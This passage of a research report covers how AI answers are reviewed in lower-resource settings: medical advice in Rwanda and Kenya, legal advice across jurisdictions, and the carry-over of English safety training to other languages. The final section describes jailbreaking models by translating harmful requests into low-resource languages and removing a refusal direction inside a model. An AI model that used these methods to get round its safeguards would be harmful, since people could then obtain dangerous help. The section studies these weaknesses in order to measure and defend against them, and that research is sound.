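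The Rwandan study comes closest to review by local experts in a local language. Fourteen general practitioners, six senior nurses and five models answered the community health workers' questions. Six senior doctors then rated a random sample of the answers on 11 criteria, including understanding of local context and the likelihood of harm. They worked in two groups, and within each group two doctors scored separately, discussed any difference of more than one point and dropped the questions they couldn't settle. That left 401 questions in English and 105 in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language.

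The two best models averaged about 4.5 out of 5, and one of them scored 0.83 points higher than the general practitioners. In Kinyarwanda, the models scored about 0.15 points lower but still higher than the clinicians, except for Meditron, a specialised medical model whose output was unusable. The doctors seemed to rate long, structured answers more highly, which probably helped the models, but a health worker treating a sick child may prefer a short answer.

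Even these doctors often disagreed. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) reports an average kappa of 0.32 between pairs of six clinicians who rated answers to the Rwandan questions. The clinicians noticed demographic bias in some of the roughly 3,000 answers, while five model judges detected none of it. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design in Kenya, where panels of doctors rated answers to 507 local cases without knowing who had written each answer.

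Smaller projects often rely on far fewer clinicians. *Aletheia* (2026), a Ugandan tool that suggests diagnoses, began its clinical evaluation with only two clinician reviewers, both of whom co-authored the paper and so have a stake in the tool. Its developers plan a larger study with clinical officers and doctors at several sites and at least 500 patient cases.

### What happened to patients in Nairobi

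AfriMed-QA, HealthBench, its Japanese versions and the Rwandan study rated answers. Two studies at Penda Health, a clinic chain in and around Nairobi, also followed patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, used GPT-4o to read a clinician's notes during a visit. It showed a green tick if it found no problem, a yellow bell for moderate concerns and a red pop-up for serious ones. The clinician made every decision.

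The first study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025), compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. OpenAI, which funded the work, selected 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, to review a sample of 5,666 visits. The doctors read the visit notes without knowing which clinicians had used the tool, and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it.

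Two doctors reviewing the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error, with kappas of only 0.22 to 0.29. Random disagreement tends to hide differences between groups rather than create them, so the fall in errors is probably real, but one doctor's verdict on one visit is weak evidence. The tool's own rating was also weak evidence, since doctors found treatment errors in 34% of visits that ended with a green tick for treatment, compared with 68% after a red alert.

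Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant. About 60% of patients did not answer the phone.

Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, there were about 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer to 1 more, so the trial could not confirm a benefit. However, reviewers more often judged the diagnoses and treatment plans in the tool group's notes appropriate. The researchers estimated that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in deaths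 and hospital admissions.

Ratings can therefore improve with little or no measurable change in patients' health. An improvement was also hard to show at Penda because it already audited its clinicians and gave them regular feedback.

### Nurses, clinical officers and community health workers as reviewers

Where doctors are few, nurses and other health workers are the obvious alternative. In the Rwandan study, six nurses screened 7,143 recorded questions for completeness and rejected 1,534 of them (21%), for example because a recording was inaudible or lacked details that a clinician would need. The nurses earned about $0.48 per question. Senior doctors earned $9.17 per review, but they had the very different task of judging whether an answer was medically sound.

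Nurses may have a language advantage over doctors. When clinicians in the study could choose which language to answer in, nurses preferred Kinyarwanda and general practitioners preferred English, probably because the practitioners had trained in English. A doctor who learned all her medicine in English may be a poor judge of whether a Kinyarwanda answer will make sense to a patient.

Nurses' own answers averaged 4.08 out of 5 on maternal and newborn health, higher than the general practitioners scored on any topic, but only 3.24 on family planning. Reviewing answers is a different skill from writing them, but reviewers who leave important facts out of their own answers are unlikely to notice when a model does the same. A developer could reasonably start nurses on maternal health and send other topics to doctors. National protocols might also help by giving reviewers a written standard to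 check against. Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026) followed this approach in *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, which evaluates a tool in two public health facilities in Kenya.

Clinical officers are good at noticing advice that doesn't fit their clinic. Feedback from Penda's clinicians helped the company stop the tool from requesting tests its clinics didn't have and patient history details its staff didn't routinely collect.

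Clinical officers seem less reliable at deciding whether to follow medical advice. In the trial, a panel of experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinical officers followed 195 fully, followed 573 in part and ignored 232. The panel considered 716 of these decisions unjustified. Only 82 alerts were not rated safe and appropriate, so at least 634 of the unjustified decisions concerned advice that was. The officers' usual mistake was apparently failing to act on good advice. This does not show how well they catch bad advice, which is what a reviewer has to do.

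There is even less evidence on community health workers. The Rwandan workers supplied questions but did not grade answers. They would probably be the best judges of whether a family can carry out the advice, but their limited medical training makes them a poor choice for checking diagnoses. Researchers could compare what each group catches by planting known errors in a set of answers and counting how many each group finds, but none of these studies did that.

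### Whether review should delay AI help

Some people argue that AI is most valuable where clinicians are scarce, so review should not delay its use. Care there is often poor already. In low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions occur among people who had reached the health system, according to Agweyu and colleagues. In Rwanda, senior doctors rated a model's answers more highly than those of general practitioners, and each answer cost less than half a cent, compared with $5.43 for a general practitioner's. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer who credits AI Consult with helping her catch a baby's possible heart defect, which a specialist then confirmed. She says she would otherwise have sent the child home.

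Others reply that a place with few clinicians also has few people to notice when a model is wrong. Vota (2026), in *How to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence Systems for LMIC Usage*, argues that medical experts should confirm that a chatbot's answers are accurate before anyone tests its effect on health in a trial. A mistake in one model can reach every clinic that uses it. In the Penda trial, the experts rated 4.2% of red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Penda sees about 400,000 patients a year. If 35% of visits triggered a red alert, as they did by the end of the first study, almost 6,000 alerts a year would be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, which is now old, but somebody would have to check whether they do.

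The choice depends largely on how long review takes. Ten reviewers working five hours a week each could finish the 100 hours needed for 300 answers in two weeks. By the trial's best estimate, withholding the tool from all of Penda's patients for those two weeks would lead to about 77 more treatment failures, though the plausible range runs from 200 more to 15 fewer. That harm matters, but a review could make up for it by finding one common and dangerous error. A year's delay would be much harder to justify.

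The review would also take few clinicians away from patients. The 2,000 hours a year estimated earlier for one field in one language are about the work of one full-time nurse, and Madagascar has 10,000 nurses. Using specialists could disrupt care more, since a country may have only a handful.

Penda's record does not support skipping review. Before the wider rollout, its quality team read 100 randomly chosen cases from an early version of the tool and found no unsafe advice. The company then tested and adjusted a new version, and it investigated reports of harm once the tool was in use. The audit was useful but small. The trial's experts later put 1.1% of red alerts in their worst category. If the same share of answers were unsafe, a sample of 100 would contain no unsafe answers about a third of the time.

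A clinic waiting for an AI model to pass review could use a system without AI in the meantime. Penda's earlier system, for example, used fixed decision trees to remind clinicians of national guidelines for common conditions. Within a year of its introduction, alongside other improvements, the share of care that followed the guidelines rose from a national baseline of 40% to over 90%.

Review after release is more expensive. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that if each asked one question every working day, checking every answer would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of what the study paid its doctors. Checking a random sample would cost far less. At the study's full rate, having two doctors review each of 3,000 answers would cost about $55,000. If they found no unsafe answers, the rule of three would put the failure rate below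 about 0.1%.

Reviewing a sample of answers can show how often a model fails, but it won't protect a patient who gets a bad answer. In a clinic, a nurse or clinical officer may still catch the mistake. Someone who asks a chatbot at home may have nobody to check the answer, so the case for review before release is stronger for home use than it was at Penda.

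## Reviewing legal answers outside the best-covered jurisdictions

A lawyer is much less useful than a doctor for reviewing answers meant for people in another country. The doctor can still catch many errors because, for example, aluminium phosphide is as poisonous in London as in Kano. *Place Matters* (2025) points out that the laws behind most personal legal problems, such as family, employment and tenancy law, vary between countries and often within them. A reviewer who knows Toronto's tenancy law may know little about Sydney's, and a model may have the same gap.

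The right answer also depends on the date. In 2014 Thailand's Supreme Court decided the case of a woman who had died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary. Her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund, but the court refused because the statute did not list siblings among the heirs. A 2015 amendment added them. Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) show in *NitiBench+* that a model given the amended text wrongly awards the sister the money. They also checked 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that about half cite law that has since changed.

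A legal answer can cite a real authority and still be wrong. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that the cited authority must support the claim in the relevant jurisdiction and court on the relevant date. A developer therefore needs separate legal reviewers for almost every jurisdiction.

Countries with laws in common can share some reviewers. European Union regulations apply in every member state, and 17 mostly French-speaking African countries share a body of business law known as OHADA. A commercial lawyer in Dakar could review many company-law answers for Abidjan, but not answers about divorce there.

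### One poem under three copyright laws

An international safety test of two models in ten languages included prompts meant to tempt the models into helping with copyright infringement. Canada's AI safety institute, which reviewed the Cantonese answers, concluded that one of these prompts, about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, was invalid. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) explains that Canadian copyright in Eliot's work ended on 1 January 2016, because he died in 1965 and the term was 50 years after the author's death. A reviewer who trusted the test's label would have marked an answer unsafe for helping a Canadian copy the poem, even though the copying was legal.

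The label would have been right in Britain, where copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, so Eliot's work is protected until the end of 2035. In the United States, the term for works of this age runs from publication. *The Waste Land*, published in 1922, has been free to copy there since 1998, but *Four Quartets*, published as a book in 1943, remains in copyright until the end of 2038. A request to reprint *Four Quartets* is therefore harmless in Canada but could involve infringement in Britain and the United States.

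At the end of 2022, Canada lengthened its copyright term to 70 years after the author's death, without reviving copyrights that had already expired. Someone who read only the current rule would add 70 years to 1965, the year T. S. Eliot died, and wrongly conclude that his work is still protected in Canada. A reviewer has to know the old term and the date of the change.

The language of the prompt did not determine which law applied either. The Canadian institute had the prompts translated into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by the law and culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. The choice made no difference for this poem because Hong Kong also uses a 50-year copyright term, but it could easily matter for a question about tax or divorce.

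### What a reviewer must know in each legal system

In civil-law systems, which cover most of continental Europe and Latin America and parts of Asia, law comes mainly from comprehensive codes and statutes. A reviewer has to know the relevant code, its amendments and the regulations that fill in the details. The regulations are easy to overlook. For example, Saudi Arabia's data protection law leaves the 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach to separate regulations, but models often attributed it to an article of the law itself (Alrajeh, 2026, *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*).

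Common-law systems, such as those of England, Australia and most of the United States, rely on past court decisions as well as statutes, and those decisions bind lower courts. A reviewer there must know how judges have interpreted a statute and whether a higher court has since overruled that interpretation. This can be hard to find out where rulings are unpublished or kept in paper files at the courthouse. Local lawyers may know of such rulings only because they or their colleagues argued the cases.

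Many countries mix legal systems. India combines common-law principles with written statutes, and Nigeria combines both with Islamic law in its northern states and the customary law of many communities.

Islamic law has several recognised schools, which can give different answers to the same question. Suppose a woman dies leaving a husband and two full sisters. The husband's fixed share is 1/2 and the sisters' joint share is 2/3, which add up to 7/6 of the estate. Sunni schools reduce every share in proportion, so the husband gets 3/7 and the sisters 4/7. The main Shia school gives the husband his full half and leaves the sisters the rest. From an estate of $84,000, the husband receives $36,000 under the first rule and $42,000 under the second.

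A marking key with one correct answer would penalise a model for following the other school. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) raises this problem about Islamic jurisprudence in general. The arithmetic is no longer much of an obstacle, since two 2025 models scored above 90% on dividing estates in *Assessing Large Language Models on Islamic Legal Reasoning* (2025). A reviewer contributes mainly by knowing which school the local court follows.

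Customary law is often unwritten and can differ between neighbouring communities. A reviewer must know both the custom and whether the courts still enforce it. In 2014, for example, Nigeria's Supreme Court struck down an Igbo custom that prevented daughters from inheriting from their fathers. A model that learned the custom from older books might still present it as the law.

Every legal system also has its own procedures, including deadlines, forms, fees and rules on which office accepts a claim. A tenant who gets a perfect explanation of her rights may still lose if she files in the wrong court.

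### When clients and statutes use different languages

Senegal publishes its laws in French, Mozambique in Portuguese and Nigeria mostly in English, but many people in these countries would ask a legal question in Wolof, Makhuwa or Hausa. A reviewer has to check the rule in one language and the advice in another. Two people can share this work, with a lawyer checking the rule and a bilingual generalist checking the wording. But they need to talk to each other, because a translation can misstate the rule. For example, if a statute requires notice by letter, but the everyday word for "notice" in the client's language could mean a phone call, only someone who knows both the requirement and the meaning of the word will see the mistake.

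The lawyer must also come from the right country, since Nigerian law has English roots and the law of neighbouring Niger derives from French law.

Alrajeh's experiment suggests that a model's accuracy can depend more on which law a question covers than on the language of the question. The questions covered two data protection laws, the European Union's GDPR and the Saudi law, in both Arabic and English. When three freely available models had to name the article that covers a topic, they were right 94% to 100% of the time for the GDPR but only 7% to 40% for the Saudi law. The language of the question made no consistent difference. Usage limits stopped the experiment after 372 of 720 planned answers, but the gap between the two laws is far too large to be due to chance.

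This result may not carry over to Hausa or Wolof, which models write much worse than Arabic. But it means a Saudi company gains little by asking in English, and a developer learns little from testing Arabic with questions about European law.

### The supply of lawyers

The United States has about 1.3 million lawyers. Japan has over a third as many people but fewer than 50,000 lawyers, although other licensed professions there do some of the work that American lawyers do. Brazil holds its bar exam three times a year. According to *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), each sitting attracts over 100,000 candidates, of whom 20% to 45% pass. At least 60,000 people therefore qualify each year, more than the total number of lawyers in Japan.

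Brazil has many lawyers who can read Mozambique's statutes, but they can't fill its shortage of reviewers because they haven't studied those statutes and don't know how the courts apply them. Some small or poor countries have only a few hundred lawyers. If a country has 300, 90% of them work in the main local language, 90% of those are up to date and 2% of the remainder are available, about five people are left to cover every area of law.

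Legal answers can also take longer to review than medical ones. For *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), people with legal training needed more than an hour to annotate each American court opinion. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) describes a study that gave a lawyer up to six hours to do each task, rather than to check it. If each review took an hour, having two reviewers check each of 300 answers would take 600 hours instead of the 100 estimated earlier. The same assurance in ten areas of law would take 6,000 hours for a single country, or almost five years for five lawyers each giving five hours a week.

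### How researchers have built legal tests

The cheapest way to get expert answers is to reuse work that experts have already done. For *LEXam*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) collected 340 exams from the University of Zurich, where law professors had written both the questions and the model answers. *GreekBarBench* (2025) draws on the Greek bar exam. Akarajaradwong and colleagues used court decisions, which contain the facts, the verdict and the judges' reasoning. AI models extracted 1,670 cases from decisions of three Thai courts, and people checked each one against the original ruling. *ALARB* (2025) similarly uses more than 13,000 Saudi commercial cases.

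*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) describes a test written from scratch in Colombia. Law students at five workshops between November 2025 and March 2026 contributed 415 questions, and the project's legal team and other students wrote 669 more.

| Test | Source of the answers | Human checks | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues (Switzerland) | law professors | three legal experts graded 50 model answers | GPT-5: 70 out of 100 on open questions |
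| *GreekBarBench* (Greece) | bar exam | two lawyers graded answers to 87 questions from five models per exam | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 7.55 out of 10 |
| Manrique and colleagues (Colombia) | students and a legal team | three specialists reviewed the questions; one expert and two students checked 323 automated grades | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 90.5% on multiple choice; GPT-5.4: 0.45 out of 1 on written answers |
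| Akarajaradwong and colleagues (Thailand) | courts | annotators checked every case against the ruling | Claude Fable 5.1: 7.78 out of 10 with a search tool |

The scores are not comparable, because the tests use different scales and models. Only the Thai test includes models from late 2026. In all four tests, AI models did most or all of the grading of written answers.

The Colombian test illustrates the shortage of reviewers. Three specialists covered ten areas of law, and most areas had only one. They worked with a legal assistant, and 93% of the questions that passed had been edited at least once. Still, they approved a tax question with an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". A second independent reviewer might have caught the error.

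The team also checked the automated grades. The model judge rated only 8.8% of the sampled answers as useful to a practising lawyer, while the human team rated 41.8% as useful. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the humans did. A developer could therefore use it to choose the better of two models, but not to decide whether either is good enough for a Colombian law office.

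Lawyers also disagree with one another. The three experts who graded the Swiss answers differed by almost two points on average on a ten-point scale, with a weighted kappa of 0.49. The two Greek lawyers agreed more closely, with a score of 0.74 on a related measure. They marked the facts, the cited articles and the analysis separately, which may have helped.

Pay for such work can be modest. *LexGenius* (2025), another legal test, paid nine master's students in law $15 an hour, more than research assistants usually earned locally. Students can write questions and look up citations, but a developer would need practising lawyers to explain what happens in local courts.

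### Foreign law and missing facts

Models may fill gaps in their knowledge with American or European law. The clearest evidence comes from questions that don't name a country. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) gave seven models 60 short prompts, such as "Legal protections against discrimination", in English and Chinese. When told to give a single answer, the models based 74.5% of their English responses on American law and 53.3% of their Chinese responses on China's. All seven models, American and Chinese, showed the same pattern. Without that instruction, the English responses were more often general or compared several countries.

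Most real questions are more detailed than these bare prompts and often contain clues about the country. But a Chinese speaker in Germany who asks about unemployment insurance could still get an answer based on Chinese law, and a reviewer in Beijing might approve it because it is correct in China.

When the question names the law, models' errors seem to come less often from importing foreign law than from not knowing the local law. Alrajeh asked models which Saudi articles grant rights that exist in the GDPR but not in the Saudi law, such as the right to move personal data to another company. In 15 such answers, the models never gave the GDPR's article number. When models cited the wrong Saudi article, it was often close to the right one, which makes the error hard for a non-lawyer to spot. But a model that cites any Saudi article for a right to move data has still attributed a European rule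 to Saudi law.

The other tests don't separate mistakes caused by applying foreign law from other mistakes. In Colombia, 45.2% of the citations that a model judge checked pointed to a real norm that did not support the claim, but the researchers did not report how many of the underlying rules came from abroad. In the Swiss exams, models scored lower on Swiss law than on international law, which could reflect either imported rules or limited knowledge of Swiss law. *CrossLex* (2026) is better suited to identifying imported rules because it gives models the same facts under the law of China, California and Germany and checks whether they match each conclusion to the right jurisdiction.

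A client may leave out other facts besides the country. A tenant who asks whether her landlord can keep the deposit may not mention that she left early or that she never signed a lease. Exam questions and court decisions rarely test for such omissions, because someone has already selected the relevant facts.

A project in Singapore aims to fill this gap. Scale AI (2026), the company behind the Outlier platform, announced in July that it was building a large test of Singapore law with the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). The test will measure whether models know the law, notice when important facts are missing and ask useful questions. The partners plan to publish part of it where possible, but the announcement contains no results. Local lawyers need to help design such a test, because local rules determine which facts are needed.

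### Whether official texts can replace local reviewers

With retrieval, a model searches official texts and reads the relevant sections before it answers, so a developer might argue that it no longer needs to remember the law. If the model can quote the current statute, a local reviewer may seem unnecessary.

The Thai test offers the best evidence so far, and much of it supports this view. Of 33 models, 27 scored higher with a search tool than from memory. Most of the six that did worse rarely or never used the tool. With the tool, the five best models scored within 0.4 points of what they scored when researchers gave them the sections the court had relied on. For these models, finding the right law is nearly solved, at least in Thailand. The strongest models also almost never invent citations. All 6,157 sections that Claude Fable 5.1 cited from memory existed.

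But someone has to assemble the texts. The Thai collection holds 394,943 dated versions of 106,041 sections, and the researchers' software limited each search to the law in force on the date of the decision. Most countries have nothing like it. In Senegal, researchers had to extract 7,967 articles from legal documents before they could build a legal assistant, according to *An Senegalese Legal Texts Structuration Using LLM-augmented Knowledge Graph* (2025). Such collections also need continual updating. Thailand's parliament has passed 1,031 Acts since 2002, and 55% of them amended or repealed earlier ones.

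Mistakes in the collection are hard to detect from a model's answers. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave 13 smaller models the current text of a section instead of the version the court had used. When the amendment had changed the relevant rule, scores fell by 0.45 points out of 10, but the models still cited nearly the same section numbers, so an automated check of those numbers would have missed the problem. Scores did not fall when an amendment had changed only the wording, so reviewers' time is best spent on amendments that change the rule.

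Alrajeh proposes checking every cited article against the official text before the user sees it. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but the check must cover what the article is about as well as whether it exists. In Colombia, only 1.6% of the checked citations referred to norms that don't exist, and these made up about one in 29 of the bad citations.

Models can misapply the law even when they are given the right sections. In the Thai test, the commercial models given those sections reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of their answers. The researchers chose difficult cases in which the court applied at least three provisions, so the models would probably do better on everyday questions. Still, someone who receives a wrong answer will see the correct statute quoted accurately, and only a person who knows how Thai courts read that statute is likely to object.

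Asking several models and taking the majority answer is a poor substitute for that person. On the Colombian multiple-choice questions, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model. Those models answered from memory. Access to official texts would probably correct some of their shared errors, but not a shared misreading of the text.

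Retrieval is weakest where the law isn't written down or isn't online, as with customary law, unpublished rulings and the habits of a particular court. In common-law systems, retrieval also has to find the right precedent. *Augmented Question-guided Retrieval (AQgR) of Indian Case Law* (2025) criticises existing Indian search systems for finding cases with similar facts rather than similar legal issues.

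Official texts can therefore save local lawyers much time without replacing them. A lawyer who sees the right section next to the answer doesn't have to look it up, which might cut an hour's review to 20 minutes. At that speed, checking 300 answers twice would take 200 hours instead of 600. Published court decisions save even more time, since the judges have already supplied the verdict and the reasoning. Countries with few lawyers often publish few decisions too, so their lawyers would have to write the answers used to test a model.

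## Whether safety training in English holds in other languages

Some requests, such as those for help making a nerve agent, are dangerous everywhere, and developers teach models to refuse them mostly with English examples. If models then refused them in every language, a developer could test the refusals in English and save its local reviewers for questions whose answers depend on the place. For example, a lawyer in Toronto can't tell whether advice about a Sydney tenancy is right.

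Cross-lingual transfer is when behaviour a model learns in one language carries over to another. Researchers measure it by giving a model the same harmful requests in English and in another language and comparing how often it refuses. Small differences matter because if a model refuses 99% of such requests in English and 95% in Hausa, a harmful request is five times as likely to succeed in Hausa.

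Early tests found much larger gaps. In their review, Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which translating harmful requests into low-resource languages got GPT-4 to comply 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages. In 2024, one team found harmful answers about three times as likely in low-resource languages, and another found that safety training mainly helped in languages already common in a model's training text. Developers have since replaced all the models in these tests.

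### Commercial models in ten languages

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) found more mixed results in a much larger comparison, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They tested 16 commercial models on MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in English and nine other languages, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. They ran most of the models at four levels of randomness in the answers, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, giving about 1.9 million answers in total. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 2.3% to 28.1%.

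A failure rate doesn't explain why a Swahili answer was unsafe. The model may be careless in every language, the request may be hard to recognise as harmful, or something may go wrong only in Swahili. To separate these causes, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, the method from educational testing that Marivate suggests for choosing questions. Their formula for the probability of a safe answer is:

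P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5. The other symbols mean the following:

- θ is the model's general tendency to answer safely.
- δ adjusts that tendency for one model in one language.
- β is how hard the prompt is to answer safely in English.
- γ is the difficulty that a language adds to every prompt.
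- τ is the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language, after allowing for everything else.
- α is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

English is the reference point, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there.

Suppose α = 1, θ = 1 and β = δ = 0. In English, the probability of a safe answer is σ(1), or 0.73. In a language where γ = 0.3 and τ = 1.2, it is σ(1 − 1.5) = σ(−0.5), or 0.38. With γ alone it would be 0.67, so τ causes most of the fall. A larger α makes the fall steeper. At 2.72, the study's average, the probability would drop from 0.94 to 0.20.

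A developer can estimate γ from any reasonable sample of prompts in a language, but τ varies with each prompt and language, so finding it requires testing that prompt in that language. Of the prompts that could show a gap, 44% were harder in Javanese than in English, even after allowing for the language's overall effect. The figure was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages.

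Surprisingly, English was the least safe of the ten languages for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of Anthropic's Claude. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones. Configurations of one model tend to behave alike, so these 22 are weaker evidence than 22 separate models would be, but the share was about the same (6 of 16) when the team counted each model once. OpenAI's models were more often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

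The team found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of Grok's answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, so poor comprehension probably doesn't explain the result, as it did for the untrained Hausa model that refused every harmful prompt because it could barely write Hausa. In 300 examples the team read from the configurations that did worst in English, the English answers typically gave detailed help, while the answers in low-resource languages were brief refusals. The pattern, which nobody has yet explained, also appeared on a second test set, XSafety, where English was the least safe language for 22 of 53 configurations, this time including eight of OpenAI's.

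Bad translation accounts for few of the prompt-specific gaps. Automatic measures of translation quality explained about 1% of the variation in τ. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translations and found significant problems in 11%, so translation quality could hardly have explained much of the variation. But a few bad translations produced some of the most extreme values. For example, a question about hot-wiring a car was translated into Bengali as one about warming up a car. Its τ was 8.2, although the models were no longer answering the same question. Of the 50 largest gaps in these three languages, six involved poor translations, compared with about two expected by chance.

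Good translations can also change how a request comes across. The native speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme gaps. One prompt asked for an American politician's social security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. Because the sample is small, such mismatches are only a plausible cause of some gaps.

In low-resource languages, models were also more likely to refuse a prompt on some attempts and comply on others, so a reviewer can infer less from one refusal in Javanese than from one in English.

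Test results in some languages can help a good deal in predicting results in others. When the team hid all results for one language, the formula still ranked a safe result above an unsafe one 87.5% of the time. A developer could use such predictions to decide which prompts to check first in a new language. But the developer would still need answers in that language to measure whether the failure rate is 2% or 10%, because a ranking can be good at either rate.

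### What English examples alone can teach

Companies rarely say which languages they used for safety training, so we can't tell from Zhang's results how much came from English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) comes closer with a controlled experiment. The researchers started with two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, one with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and one with 70 billion. Other people had already disabled both models' refusals. The researchers used preference training to retrain each model on either 2,889 English examples or the same number in each of 12 European languages, then tested it in all 12.

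Most of the reduction in unsafe answers came from training in English. In the larger model, English-only training cut the share of unsafe answers in six lower-resource languages, including Slovenian and Latvian, from 68.7% to 9.1%, though the share in Slovenian was still 19.8%. In English, the share fell from 81.1% to almost zero. Training in all 12 languages reduced the lower-resource average to 0.8%, but it also used 12 times as many examples, which may account for part of the difference.

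In the smaller model, 3.3% of answers in the lower-resource languages were unsafe after English-only training, compared with 6.0% after training in all 12 languages. English examples even made Latvian answers slightly safer than Latvian examples did. But after English-only training, the model often stopped replying in the user's language, especially when the user wrote in German, Czech, Slovak or Slovenian. Users who can't read the reply may be protected from harmful instructions, but they also get no help.

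The experiment probably overstates how much a model with no earlier safety training would learn from English examples. Meta had given both models safety training before their refusals were disabled, so the English examples may have partly restored old behaviour. Latvian, the weakest of the 12 languages in several tests, has far more digital text than Hausa or Twi, so results may be worse in those languages.

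### Looking for refusal inside a model

If refusal depends on the same internal process in every language, there is reason to expect safety training in English to carry over to other languages. A model turns each prompt into long lists of numbers, which researchers treat as positions in a space with thousands of dimensions. They average the positions of many harmful prompts and subtract the average for harmless ones. The result, called the refusal direction, points from harmless prompts toward harmful ones. Adding this direction to the model's internal state makes the model refuse more, and removing it makes the model refuse less.

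*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested whether languages share this arrow. The researchers took the arrow from English, removed it while models answered in other languages, and measured the effect. They then repeated the test with arrows from three other languages. Whichever language the arrow came from, removing it sharply reduced refusals in almost every language, which suggests that models use much the same mechanism to refuse across languages.

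Of the 14 languages in their data, however, only Yoruba was clearly low-resource. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and tested a 14-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The model did not refuse 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. These rates include some confused or harmless replies. In Belarusian, for example, only 16% of answers counted as successful attacks.

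Pushing the model along the English arrow cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The English mechanism therefore has some effect in Bashkir and Tajik, but harmful prompts in those languages seldom trigger it on their own. Arrows taken from Bashkir and Tajik had little effect in any language, including their own. The 2025 claim of universality covered only languages in which a model already refuses reliably, and Ivanova's results suggest that this limit matters.

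The gap looks even wider in four African languages. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English prompts and then wrote localised prompts, which replace foreign settings and expressions with local ones. For each language, the team computed an arrow from harmless to harmful prompts and measured how much of the English arrow it recovered:

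retained component = (r_English · r_local) / (r_English · r_English) × 100

Here r stands for an arrow, and the dot means multiplying the matching coordinates of two arrows and adding the results. Suppose the English arrow runs 10 steps east, and the Hausa arrow runs 1 step east and 8 steps north. The top of the fraction is 10 × 1 + 0 × 8 = 10 and the bottom is 10 × 10 = 100, so the retained component is 10%. The Hausa arrow is about 8 steps long, compared with 10 for the English one, but it points mostly north. A negative value would mean the Hausa arrow points partly west.

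For translated prompts, 11 of the 12 retained components across three models and four languages were below 10%, and six were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. Swahili was negative in the other two models, so the result depends on the model as well as the language. Localising the prompts changed little, since the arrows for translated and localised prompts were nearly parallel within each language. This suggests that the main barrier in these models is the language itself.

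The African speakers also read the models' answers. One model complied with a harmful request in fluent Swahili, so it clearly understood the request. Other answers were much less coherent, with corrupted Amharic script and stray Bible verses in Twi. Such problems also affect the internal measurements, because a model that breaks Amharic words into meaningless fragments may lose a prompt's meaning before the prompt reaches any safety mechanism.

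An internal mismatch is also an uncertain guide to behaviour. Oppong and colleagues estimated that the probability of a model beginning with a standard refusal, such as "I'm sorry" or its local equivalent, averaged about 1%. The total refusal rate could be higher, since models can refuse in other words or in an unexpected language. Hausa's retained component was close to zero in all three models, yet Hausa prompts had the highest probability of a standard refusal, about 3.6%, compared with 0.2% for Swahili. If the internal measurement predicted refusals well, Hausa prompts should have had a low probability.

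These are also small models whose makers gave them no specific safety training in African languages. Larger commercial models may connect the languages better. In Zhang's tests, even Grok, the least safe model family, gave unsafe answers to only about 15% of Swahili prompts.

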